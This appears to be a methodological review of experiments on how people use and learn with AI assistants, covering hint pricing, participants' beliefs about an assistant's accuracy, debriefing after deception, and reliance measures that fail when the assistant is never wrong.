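In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to no assistant (42 in the final sample), hints at 0.1 points (43) or hints at 0.18 points (39). The 0.1-point group asked for help about twice as often on average as the 0.18-point group (6.67 requests against 3.33), but individuals varied so much that the evidence for a difference is weak (t = 1.48, p < 0.10).

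That p-value comes from a *one-sided test*, which considers only whether cheaper hints lead to more requests. This is a reasonable prediction, but a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.14. The corresponding 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one fewer request in the cheap group to about eight more. If the true difference is 3.34 requests, as it was in this sample, researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 level.

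Reward rates rose by 1.95 in the control group, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap hints. This order fits the hypothesis that easier access to help reduces learning. However, the evidence that the cheap-hint group gained less than the control group is again weak (t = 1.30, one-sided p < 0.10; the two-sided p-value would be about 0.20).

In the strongest result from the randomised groups, people who had been offered cheap hints were slower in the final phase. They took 111.8 seconds per puzzle, compared with 86.8 seconds for those offered expensive hints (p < 0.01) and 92.2 for the control group (p = 0.01). Accuracy was about the same in all three groups. Because the researchers assigned the prices at random and every hint was correct, the price is a credible explanation for the difference in speed. But they examined several outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one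 would differ by chance. A new experiment that named speed as its main outcome in advance would be more convincing.

Comparing the randomised groups is fair only if the researchers don't remove different kinds of people from each. They excluded 26 of 150 recruits, eight of them because what they said about using the AI disagreed with the log. This rule could apply only to people who had an assistant, so equally forgetful or careless people in the control group stayed in. Montgomery and colleagues warn against exclusions that depend on the assigned condition. The three groups still had similar scores in the first phase (p = 0.82), which suggests that they were similarly skilled but not that they were equally careful. Researchers can avoid the problem by excluding people only for things that happen before the assistant becomes available.

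Wu and colleagues also checked how well people's scores during the second phase predicted their scores afterwards. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. This is partly unsurprising, because the hints had supplied some of the users' correct positions. But it shows why a study of learning needs an unassisted test at the end.

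### A model of skill change

Final scores depend on how skilled people were to begin with, and a score from a few puzzles is only a rough measure of skill. Wu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that treats ability as something hidden, which they can estimate from both speed and accuracy. In the model, people with higher ability tend to place more objects correctly and to finish sooner. A person's ability in the final phase is her initial ability plus a skill change, which the model describes as

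δ = a + b × θ + c × S + ε

Here δ is the skill change, θ is initial ability, S is her solo share (the fraction of time she works before asking) averaged over the second phase, and ε is everything else that makes skill change differ between people. Solo share is in standard deviations from the average, so a is the expected skill change for someone with average ability and an average solo share.

Wu and colleagues estimate a at 0.668, which means that a typical participant improved. They estimate b at −0.531, so people who started with lower ability tended to improve more. They are mainly interested in c, which they estimate at 0.125. This means that an increase of one standard deviation in solo share goes with an additional improvement of a little under a fifth of the typical gain. Working alone for one more minute out of the 20 goes with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster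 answers in the final phase.

The 95 per cent interval for c runs from 0.002 to 0.246, so it only just excludes zero. The control group had no assistant, so its members had solo shares at or near the maximum, and the main model partly compares them with people who had one. Wu and colleagues also fitted a version with terms for the assigned conditions, so that c reflects differences between people in the same condition. The estimate fell only slightly, to 0.114, but the interval, from −0.017 to 0.245, included zero.

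When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, they found no association with skill change (estimate 0.0004, interval −0.122 to 0.124). They conclude that independent reasoning predicts learning better than the number of requests does, but the two intervals overlap so much that the data don't rule out similar associations for both. The solo-share model also better predicted the results of people they had left out when fitting it, though they describe the differences between the models as modest.

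This result and the finding that heavy users learned less may both hold, because the two papers measured use differently. The informativeness experiment counted the puzzles on which each person asked for help and compared the heaviest users with people who never asked. The price experiment counted every hint, including repeat hints on the same puzzle, and tested whether learning rose or fell steadily with the total.

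Solo share is also an imperfect measure of independent reasoning, because it counts only the time before the first request. Two people might each spend 100 seconds on a puzzle. One asks for a hint after 20 seconds and works out the other five positions herself, so her solo share is 20 per cent. The other tries for 80 seconds, gives up and asks for five hints, so his solo share is 80 per cent even though the assistant solved the puzzle for him. When each hint reveals one position, researchers would do better to record what people do after each hint as well as when they first ask.

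### Random prices and chosen effort

Participants chose how long to work before asking, so the solo-share result is an association. Slow learning could cause a low solo share rather than result from it, because someone who is slow to learn the puzzles gets stuck sooner and asks earlier.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the condition researchers assign from the share of the thinking a person then does. Someone can copy hints without thinking, or check a complete answer carefully. Three of the studies Fan reviewed randomised the kind of help people received, but none randomised how much of the thinking they did. These studies therefore do not establish that people learn less when an assistant thinks for them, though the idea is plausible and fits much of the evidence.

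In studies of computer tutors, whether the tutor's help seems to benefit students can depend on the method of analysis. In *Does help help?* (2008), Beck, Chang and colleagues found that two methods of evaluating a tutor's help suggested that it harmed learning, while a third, which they considered the strongest, suggested that it helped. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) analysed hints in a mathematics tutor. Two of its analyses estimated that asking for hints had a negative effect, but a third found that students who asked for more hints may have benefited more from the tutor overall.

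If more solo time caused more learning, making people wait for help might improve their results. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested this with a live AI tutor and 334 university students, who studied an economics text for 25 minutes. Some students could use the tutor throughout, and others had to read alone for the first ten minutes. The researchers expected the wait to help, but those who waited scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on the test (p = 0.066). They also had less time with the tutor, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that imposed solo time has the same benefits as solo time people choose.

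Other experiments have varied access to help, with mixed results. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), Karny, Mayer and colleagues varied when players of a target-catching game received an AI's suggestions, and found that the suggestions neither harmed nor improved learning. In a much longer experiment, described on the project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, more than 200 students in chess clubs trained for 12 weeks with the same automatic tips, but only some had a button that revealed the best move. Students with the button improved by 30 per cent and students without it by 64 per cent. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, those with the button were using it every three to four moves by the end, and the difference in skill persisted weeks after training.

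The chess experiment shows that offering the button reduced learning. A convincing explanation is that students clicked when they would otherwise have been thinking, but they decided for themselves when to click. The same is true of the Irvine experiments, which had much smaller differences between groups and lasted about an hour.

Researchers could study solo time by randomly varying when the help button in the Irvine puzzles becomes available, for example immediately, after 30 seconds or after 60 seconds. They would keep the price and the hints the same and include a control group without an assistant. This would show whether a delay improves learning, although people might just wait for the button instead of working on the puzzle.

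Alternatively, researchers could use the random price as what economists call an *instrument*. If a higher price makes people work alone for longer and affects learning in no other way, researchers can estimate the effect of solo time on learning by comparing the price's effect on learning with its effect on solo time. This requires a price that clearly changes behaviour. A common rule of thumb is that the t-value for the effect of price on solo time should be at least about 3.2. In the price experiment, the t-value for requests was only 1.48. A larger gap between the prices or more participants would help.

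## What participants are told and what they come to believe

Participants decide whether to use a simulated assistant based on how often they think it is right. This estimate is the assistant's *believed accuracy*, as opposed to its *true accuracy*, which a script sets. Believed accuracy can still vary when researchers fix true accuracy at 100 per cent. Every hint in the Irvine experiments was correct, but a participant who suspected that one in three was wrong would have had good reason not to pay for one.

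In *Using Tools to Help Us Think*, Weis and Wiese (2018) separately varied how reliable a tool was and how reliable participants believed it to be. Participants had to rotate objects, either in their heads or by turning a knob that rotated the object on a screen. *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that these participants used the knob less both when it became less reliable and when the researchers led them to think it was less reliable than it was.

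Expectations can affect judgements of accuracy too. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kocielnik and co-authors on a system that detected meeting requests and was right only half the time. People who expected it to raise fewer false alarms thought it was less accurate than did people who expected it to miss fewer requests.

In the informativeness experiment, two equally skilled people could make different choices about asking for a hint because they held different beliefs about the assistant's accuracy. Taking a hint reduced the score for a solved puzzle by 0.2 points. Suppose a participant solves half the puzzles alone and thinks a wrong hint would make her fail the puzzle. If she believes every hint is correct, asking raises her expected score when a hint would raise her chance of success above 62.5 per cent. If she believes only 70 per cent of hints are correct,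 a correct hint would have to raise that chance above 89 per cent.

### Saying nothing about accuracy

In both Irvine experiments, participants were told only that AI help would be available at a cost. This avoids any false statement about accuracy and resembles how people often encounter a new AI tool. But participants must then form their own initial beliefs about the AI's accuracy, and these vary widely. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured people's general trust in automation on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 8.4 percentage points higher, so a two-point difference in trust corresponds to a difference of about 17 percentage points in the initial estimate.

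Random assignment balances such differences across groups on average, but the factor under study can still change what people expect. Participants may take a higher price as a sign of better hints, or assume that an assistant is more capable if it reveals three positions instead of one.

Not telling participants how accurate the assistant is would matter less if everyone assumed that computers are always right. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect flawless performance. This expectation helps explain why people often underestimate the reliability of aids that make some mistakes.

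However, people do not expect every AI to be perfect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked 545 people to read transcripts of a 1950s game show and work out which of three contestants was telling the truth. Participants could then switch to an AI's guess. The AI was right 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and about half the participants learned the figure. Knowing it made people rely less on the AI when it was right 20 or 40 per cent of the time, but made no difference at 60 per cent, which was close to what they had expected. Spotting liars is hard, and people may expect an AI to be more accurate at logic puzzles. Researchers who don't tell participants how accurate the AI is therefore have to ask them what they assumed.

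### Saying that the assistant is sometimes wrong

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, sometimes with help from a "Meal Assistant". The instructions described it as an experimental computer system that "is right most of the time but not always", and told people to make whatever decision they thought best. Gajos and Mamykina explain that such uncertainty is typical of AI decision support. But they made every recommendation correct because they were studying how deeply people think about advice, not how much they trust it.

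The warning suits that question because it gives participants a reason to think about each recommendation. If the researchers had told participants that the assistant was perfect, it would have been sensible to copy its answers, and a failure to learn would have shown little more than that participants believed the instructions.

However, a warning does not necessarily make participants think the assistant is less accurate. Being right "most of the time" could mean 55 per cent or 95. Telling people about a system's errors can even raise their trust in it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that people trusted an automated target-recognition system more when they knew its false-alarm rate, whether that rate was low or high.

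More concrete warnings can make people check more carefully. Pereira and colleagues had 32 students save lists of words in a computer file, which they could consult during a memory test. The researchers secretly added a word to the file, and 94 per cent of the students accepted it as one they had seen. After the researchers revealed what they had done and repeated it with a new list, 72 per cent accepted the added word, while everyone still accepted the genuine word used for comparison. But these students had just learned that their file had been altered, which is more alarming than hearing that a program sometimes makes mistakes.

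### Saying that it is always right

Telling participants that every answer is correct brings their estimates of the assistant's accuracy close to its true accuracy, if they believe what they are told. It also removes much of the variation in their initial expectations.

Bhattacharya and colleagues model how disclosing an AI's accuracy affects whether people switch to its answer. In their model, a person switches if she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than she is. Without disclosure she has to estimate the AI's accuracy, and with disclosure she uses the actual figure. If she gives her own answer an 80 per cent chance of being right and expects 70 per cent from the AI, she keeps her answer, but she would switch if she learned that the AI was always right. Disclosure should therefore increase reliance on a never-wrong assistant. The game-show experiment could not test this prediction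 because none of its advisers was clearly better than people expected.

Telling participants that the assistant is never wrong would have spoiled the nutrition experiments, where advice was free and participants could have copied every recommendation. It would do less damage to the Irvine experiments, because people would still have to decide whether a correct hint was worth its price. The results would then describe people who know their assistant cannot err, and few users of real AI are in that position.

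### Deception and debriefing

A researcher who presents a script as an AI misleads participants, whatever she says about its accuracy. Gajos and Mamykina also told participants something false about how often the assistant was right. This false statement probably did little harm, since it could only make people more cautious than necessary, but researchers can often encourage the same caution honestly.

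One way to warn participants honestly that an assistant can be wrong is to make it wrong at least once. The researchers in the nutrition experiments could have added a final question with a wrong recommendation and left it out of the analysis. Researchers could instead say to participants, "We will not tell you how accurate the assistant is, so please judge for yourself." *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes instructions that called an aid "highly reliable" but "not perfect" without giving a figure. This was true of that aid, which was 90 per cent reliable, but would be false of an assistant that is never wrong. "AI systems can make mistakes" would be literally true, but a researcher who says it to make people doubt an assistant that is always right is still deceiving them.

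Researchers who deceive participants should explain the deception in a *debriefing*, a conversation or message at the end of the study. Pereira and colleagues told participants the true purpose of their experiment and why they had been deceived. In the procedure that Gajos and Mamykina describe, participants finished by seeing their scores, the average score of others, and the correct answers with explanations. The procedure did not include telling them that the Meal Assistant was simulated and had always been right.

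After a study with a never-wrong assistant, the debriefing should tell participants that the "AI" was a script, that all its answers were correct despite what the instructions said, and why the researchers set it up that way. It should also warn them that real AI systems make mistakes on similar questions. Otherwise the simulated assistant may leave participants with too much confidence in AI.

In online studies, participants who read an explanation on the last screen might pass it on to people who have yet to take part. Some of the nutrition participants, for example, were unpaid volunteers who could share the study on social media. Researchers cannot easily contact anonymous volunteers later, so the best compromise is to explain everything on the last screen and ask people to keep it to themselves.

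### A model of how belief grows

Participants can revise their starting belief as they see the assistant's answers. A common way to model this uses a *beta distribution*, which describes a person's uncertainty about a percentage with two numbers. One can think of them as the correct and incorrect answers she imagines having already seen. With seven correct and three incorrect, she expects the assistant to be right 70 per cent of the time, and her belief has the weight of 10 observations. Each answer that she can verify adds one to the matching number. After n correct answers and no mistakes, her believed accuracy is

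(7 + n) / (10 + n)

After 15 correct answers, the participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy is 22/25, or 88 per cent. The first correct answer raises the estimate by 2.7 percentage points and the fifteenth by only 0.5. She would need to see 90 correct answers to reach 97 per cent, and no number of them would bring her to 100.

The weight of the starting belief matters a great deal. The table shows believed accuracy for people who all start at 70 per cent:

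| Weight of starting belief | After 3 correct answers | After 15 correct answers | After 15, if each counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 observations | 88% | 96% | 94% |
| 10 observations | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 observations | 72% | 77% | 74% |

In the model, the price of help could also change beliefs even when every hint is correct. Someone who starts at 70 per cent with a weight of 10 would reach 82 per cent after 6.67 correct hints, the average for the cheap group in the price experiment, and 77 per cent after 3.33, the average for the expensive group. The low price would raise her estimate of the hints' accuracy by four or five points just because she saw more of them.

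People who never ask for help see no hints, so their beliefs about the assistant don't change. A participant who is too sceptical to try the assistant never finds out that it is never wrong. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same few free hints in a practice round.

### Belief updating across three tasks

Biswas and colleagues tested how closely people follow this model. They gave 240 participants a simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order. It was right 30 per cent of the time when detecting grammatical errors, 60 per cent when planning a day trip and 90 per cent when answering questions about images. In each of the 10 rounds per task, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had worked alone, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

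The researchers found the weight of each participant's starting belief by asking what the participant would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. A starting belief of 70 per cent that would rise to 75 per cent after one correct answer has a weight of five, because (3.5 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.75.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about 52 per cent as far as the model prescribed. This estimate comes from the 3,430 updates that passed the strictest check on whether people's answers to the hypothetical questions made sense. Looser checks kept up to 6,560 updates and gave estimates of 47 to 49 per cent.

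Moving at half the model's rate is slightly different from counting each answer as half an observation. Under the model, our participant goes from 70 to 88 per cent. She reaches about 79 per cent if she makes 52 per cent of each step, compared with 83 if she counts each answer as half. The gap grows over a long session, because someone who counts each answer as half eventually gets close to 100 per cent, while someone who makes 52 per cent of each step levels off at about 86. Ten rounds per task are too few to show which is more realistic. The experiment also cannot show how people respond to an assistant that never errs, since even the best one made a mistake in its 10 rounds.

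Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about three points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Some of this could reflect a habit of giving high ratings, although the analysis allowed for stable differences between people. The assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted what participants believed at the start of the next, but only when the analysis left out their belief at the end of the first. This is better evidence of a causal effect because the tasks came in random order. But each task had only one level of accuracy, so something else about the task could have been the cause. Researchers who use a never-wrong assistant in one task and a fallible one in another should therefore randomise the order.

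Believed accuracy strongly predicted who let the AI answer. In the analysis that included both belief and self-confidence, people who believed the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher had 21 per cent higher odds of handing over the question. That is the difference between handing it over 50 per cent of the time and about 55 per cent. People whose self-confidence was 10 points higher had 14 per cent lower odds. Biswas and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random, so these are associations, but they fit with Weis and Wiese's finding that changing people's beliefs changes how much they use a tool.

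### Whether participants can check the answers

Participants can learn that an assistant is always right only if they can check what it tells them. In the Irvine experiments, they saw the solution after every puzzle, so they could check every hint. In the nutrition experiments, they got no feedback on the questions where the assistant helped until the test was over, so until then they could judge its recommendations only by what they already knew about food.

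Participants in Gajos and Mamykina's study saw few recommendations. The study divided eight nutrition concepts among three conditions, only one of which included the assistant, so each person had its help on two or three questions. If the assistant had been 80 per cent accurate, about half the people with three assisted questions would still have seen no error (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and many of the others would not have recognised one. Perfect accuracy guaranteed that everyone received good information, but participants' beliefs about the assistant must have come mostly from the instructions and their own expectations.

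Both sets of experiments report 100 per cent accuracy, but they differ importantly in what participants could know about it. The Irvine participants heard nothing about accuracy but could gather evidence of it, while the nutrition participants received a warning and almost no evidence to contradict it.

Even with feedback, people's ratings of trust may not follow an assistant's performance. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports that, with immediate feedback, trust depended on the automation's initial reliability but did not follow later changes. In Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 for the other. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did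 not differ. Biswas and colleagues instead asked participants for the probability that the next answer would be right, and those estimates did respond to performance. Trust ratings may behave differently because "trust" can mean many things besides accuracy.

### Measuring believed accuracy

Researchers should therefore ask about accuracy directly. The survey at the end of the price experiment asked people who had an assistant to rate its accuracy from 0 to 100. Wu and colleagues had written the survey for a pilot study and kept it for consistency, but in their analysis they used only the answers about whether people had used the AI. The unused ratings would be easy to interpret, because true accuracy was 100 and any lower rating shows how far a participant underestimated it. Comparing the ratings at the two prices would also show whether people who paid less for hints came to think the hints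 were more accurate.

A rating at the end does not measure what participants believed when they were deciding whether to ask for a hint. It is better to also ask them before the first assisted puzzle, for example, "If you asked for a hint now, how likely is it that the hint would be correct?" Asking after every puzzle would give a fuller picture, but it might make people think more about accuracy. Researchers could check for this by asking only a random half of participants.

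Researchers can adjust for a belief recorded before participants learn the price of hints, just as they can adjust for scores on the first unassisted test. If the belief is recorded later, the price may have affected it, and adjusting for it can bias the comparison in the same way as sorting people by how much help they used.

Researchers can also vary believed accuracy deliberately. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers led people to expect an automated system to be 90, 75 or 60 per cent reliable. Its actual reliability was 75 per cent, so two of the three introductions had to be misleading. With a never-wrong assistant, researchers can change beliefs without saying anything false about accuracy, by telling a random half of participants that every hint is correct and telling the others nothing. Among people who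 know and accept that every hint is correct, different beliefs about accuracy cannot explain a difference in results between cheap and expensive hints.

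## Measuring reliance when the advice is never wrong

Researchers have to record what participants do with an assistant's advice, as well as asking what they believe about the assistant. Most use a two-step procedure, in which a participant answers a question alone, sees the assistant's answer and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It suits an assistant that is sometimes wrong, because it shows whether the advice moved people towards the right answer or away from it. When the assistant is never wrong, several of the usual measures have the same value, and researchers cannot calculate others.

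### The usual measures

The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the assistant's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed her answer to the assistant's. Both measure how much people follow advice, but not whether they were right to follow it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures of appropriate reliance. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people who first answer wrongly switch to the right answer after receiving correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people keep a right answer after receiving wrong advice. Neither measure counts questions where the advice matched the first answer, because researchers can't tell whether the participant then relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

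Srinivasan and Thomason also start from initial disagreements. Their over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people switched to, and their under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they did not switch to. On questions with two options, these rates equal 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR.

Suppose a participant answers 20 two-option questions, gets 12 right, and then sees advice from an assistant. She always keeps her answer when the assistant agrees with it. The first assistant is right on 16 of the 20 questions. It disagrees with her on eight and is right on six of those. She switches to its answer on five of the six, and on one of the two where it is wrong. A second assistant is right on all 20, so it disagrees with her only on the eight questions she got wrong, and she switches on six of them.

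| Measure | Formula | Assistant right on 16 of 20 | Assistant right on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | Right final answers ÷ all final answers | 16/20 = 80% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the assistant's ÷ all final answers | 18/20 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the assistant's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 6/8 = 75% | 6/8 = 75% |
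| RAIR | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers followed by right advice | 5/6 = 83% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Under-reliance rate | Refusals to switch to right advice ÷ disagreements where the advice was right | 1/6 = 17% | 2/8 = 25% |
| RSR | Right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice | 1/2 = 50% | 0/0 |
| Over-reliance rate | Switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements where the advice was wrong | 1/2 = 50% | 0/0 |

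The participant agrees with both assistants equally often and switches equally often, but 80 per cent of her final answers are right with one and 90 per cent with the other. Because the agreement and switch fractions do not show this difference, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also reported RAIR and RSR. Participants in that study answered logical-reasoning questions with an AI that gave misleading advice on two of every six questions.

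Readers should also check which questions a rate leaves out. Some researchers count every question with wrong advice, even those where the participant had already made the same mistake. By that count, the participant in the example accepted three of the first assistant's four wrong answers, so her over-reliance rate would be 75 per cent instead of 50.

### What happens to each measure at 100 per cent

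If the assistant is always right, agreeing with it is the same as being right, so researchers who report both agreement and accuracy are reporting the same result twice. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, for example, anyone who chose the meal the assistant recommended chose correctly.

When the advice is never wrong, a participant who initially disagrees with it is always mistaken. The switch fraction therefore equals RAIR, and the under-reliance rate is 100 per cent minus that fraction. If a new interface raises the switch fraction from 60 to 75 per cent, RAIR must also rise from 60 to 75 per cent and under-reliance must fall from 40 to 25 per cent. All three measures come from the same count, so reporting them together adds no evidence beyond what any one of them provides.

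When the advice is never wrong, RSR and the over-reliance rate are both zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Analysis software may leave the result blank, or a researcher may enter zero. An over-reliance rate of zero would suggest that participants resisted wrong advice, when they never received any. The right entry is "not applicable". This matters to many researchers, since 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported over-reliance.

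Even the measures that can still be calculated when the advice is never wrong may rest on few observations. Someone who gets 18 of 20 questions right on her own disagrees with the assistant only twice, so her RAIR can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Someone who gets all 20 right never disagrees with it and so has no RAIR. An average across participants therefore leaves out those with perfect scores and includes noisy figures for those who made only a few mistakes. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing harder questions, and they should report how many disagreements each average is based on.

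Some researchers show the advice with the question and never ask for a first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this because it resembles many real decisions, and because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. With a never-wrong assistant, researchers can still estimate the switch fraction if a randomly assigned control group answers the same questions alone. If the control group gets 60 per cent right and the assisted group gets 90 per cent right, the advice has corrected 30 of the 40 percentage points of error, so the estimated switch fraction is 75 per cent. This estimate assumes that people who would have been right alone stay right when the assistant agrees with them.

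None of these measures fits the Irvine puzzles well, because participants could ask for a hint before submitting an answer, and each hint gave only part of the solution. If researchers log which objects a participant has placed when she asks for a hint, they can instead count the wrong positions she corrects afterward.

### Discernment and readiness to accept

A participant may accept right advice at a high rate because she is good at recognising it or because she accepts nearly any advice. *Signal detection theory*, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it by treating right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise.

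The calculation needs two rates. Let h be the share of right advice that a person accepts, and f the share of wrong advice that she accepts. The theory then gives her two scores:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. The first score, d′, measures *discernment*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second score, c, measures reluctance to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and is negative for people who accept it readily.

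Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of whether videos were fake. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and considerably reluctant to adopt either. They conclude that both problems held people back.

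When the assistant is never wrong, researchers can measure h, the rate at which a participant accepts right advice, but not f, the rate at which she accepts wrong advice. That leaves one equation, z(h) = d′/2 − c, with two unknowns: d′, her ability to tell right advice from wrong, and c, her general tendency to reject advice. A participant who accepts 90 per cent of right advice could have a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0, and would then accept only 10 per cent of wrong advice. She could also have a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28, and would then accept 90 per cent of wrong advice. More trials would make the estimate of h more precise but would not show which of these is true.

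A standard statistical correction doesn't help either. Researchers often add half an acceptance and one trial to each category, so that rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent don't produce infinite scores. If there was no wrong advice, the correction gives an f of 0.5 divided by 1, or 50 per cent. The software will then print a plausible d′, even though this f comes entirely from the correction and not from participants' responses.

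An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows what researchers lose when the advice is never wrong. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that either did or did not highlight the words that led to its answer. The AI was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews on which it was right only half the time. Highlighting raised RAIR, the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI was right, from 30 to 39 per cent. RSR, the share of right first answers that people kept when the AI was wrong, fell only from 72 to 69 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Schemmer and colleagues infer that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. If all the advice had been right, they would have seen the rise in RAIR but could not have measured RSR, and so could not have drawn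 this inference.

Their figures also show why researchers need to look at both rates together. Without highlighting, people accepted only 30 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, which gives an RSR of 72 per cent. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI recommended. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it reflects reluctance to change answers much more than an ability to tell right advice from wrong.

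*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. A study with only right advice would have found the increase but could not have made the comparison that led to this warning.

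### How much people rely and how well

Discernment matters for performance only if some advice is wrong. On questions with two options, a person is right if she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. If p is the assistant's accuracy, then

final accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

In this formula, h and f cover all the advice a person receives, including advice that matches what she already thought. When p is 1, the second term, which contains f, disappears.

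Suppose Ana accepts all advice, so her h and f are both 1. Ben accepts 90 per cent of right advice and 10 per cent of wrong advice. Cleo accepts 90 per cent of each.

| Assistant's accuracy | Ana (h = 1, f = 1) | Ben (h = 0.9, f = 0.1) | Cleo (h = 0.9, f = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 74% |

Ana is always exactly as accurate as her assistant, and Ben is right 90 per cent of the time whatever the assistant's accuracy. An experiment with a perfect assistant would therefore rank Ana above Ben, but they would tie if the assistant were 90 per cent accurate, and Ben would do better if it were less accurate than that. With a perfect assistant, the experiment would also find no difference between Ben and Cleo, although Ben would outscore her by 16 percentage points with an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time. Real people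 might change how readily they accept advice as they discover how good it is, and the table does not account for this.

Schoeffer and colleagues describe this as a difference between the quantity of reliance, meaning how often people follow the AI, and its quality, meaning how well they choose when to follow it. With an AI that is 70 per cent accurate, people who follow 70 per cent of its recommendations can be between 40 and 100 per cent accurate, depending on which ones they follow. With an AI that is 90 per cent accurate, people who follow 90 per cent can be between 80 and 100 per cent accurate. With a perfect AI, the range shrinks to a single value, because people's final accuracy equals the share of recommendations they follow.

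Schoeffer and colleagues score quality by where people fall within the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. When the AI is perfect, the range has zero width, so this score is also zero divided by zero.

They also describe two hypothetical types of explanation, each of which raises accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent when the AI is 70 per cent accurate. One makes people more selective, so that they follow 30 per cent of recommendations instead of 50. The other makes people follow 90 per cent, with little regard to which are right. With a perfect AI, following fewer recommendations lowers accuracy and following more raises it, so a researcher who used a never-wrong assistant to choose between the two explanations would pick the one that encourages compliance.

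People can reach similar accuracy while judging evidence differently, even when the AI does make mistakes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people performed about equally well with different AI designs, but those whose AI made recommendations needed less evidence before they decided. Experts also needed less evidence when the AI made recommendations.

Perfect accuracy also rules out *complementarity*, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it achieves complementarity. A participant with a never-wrong assistant can at best match the assistant's performance, so her reliance can't meet that standard.

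### What researchers can still measure

Requests for help can still measure reliance because they do not depend on the assistant's mistakes. Researchers can count them and record how much help people want and when they want it. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a crowded board. Some participants clicked a button and chose how many moves the AI should make. Others decided before each puzzle how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in. This limit shows how long they intended to keep trying, and the puzzle's difficulty could not yet have affected it. All participants could also interrupt the AI, which shows when they thought they had received enough help.

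Prices make such records easier to interpret. In the Rush Hour experiment, each AI move cost five cents and each second cost one cent. If we ignore the time the AI takes to move, a participant earns more by buying a move whenever she would need more than five seconds to find it herself. Researchers can use this benchmark to see whether she asks for moves more or less often than would maximise her earnings.

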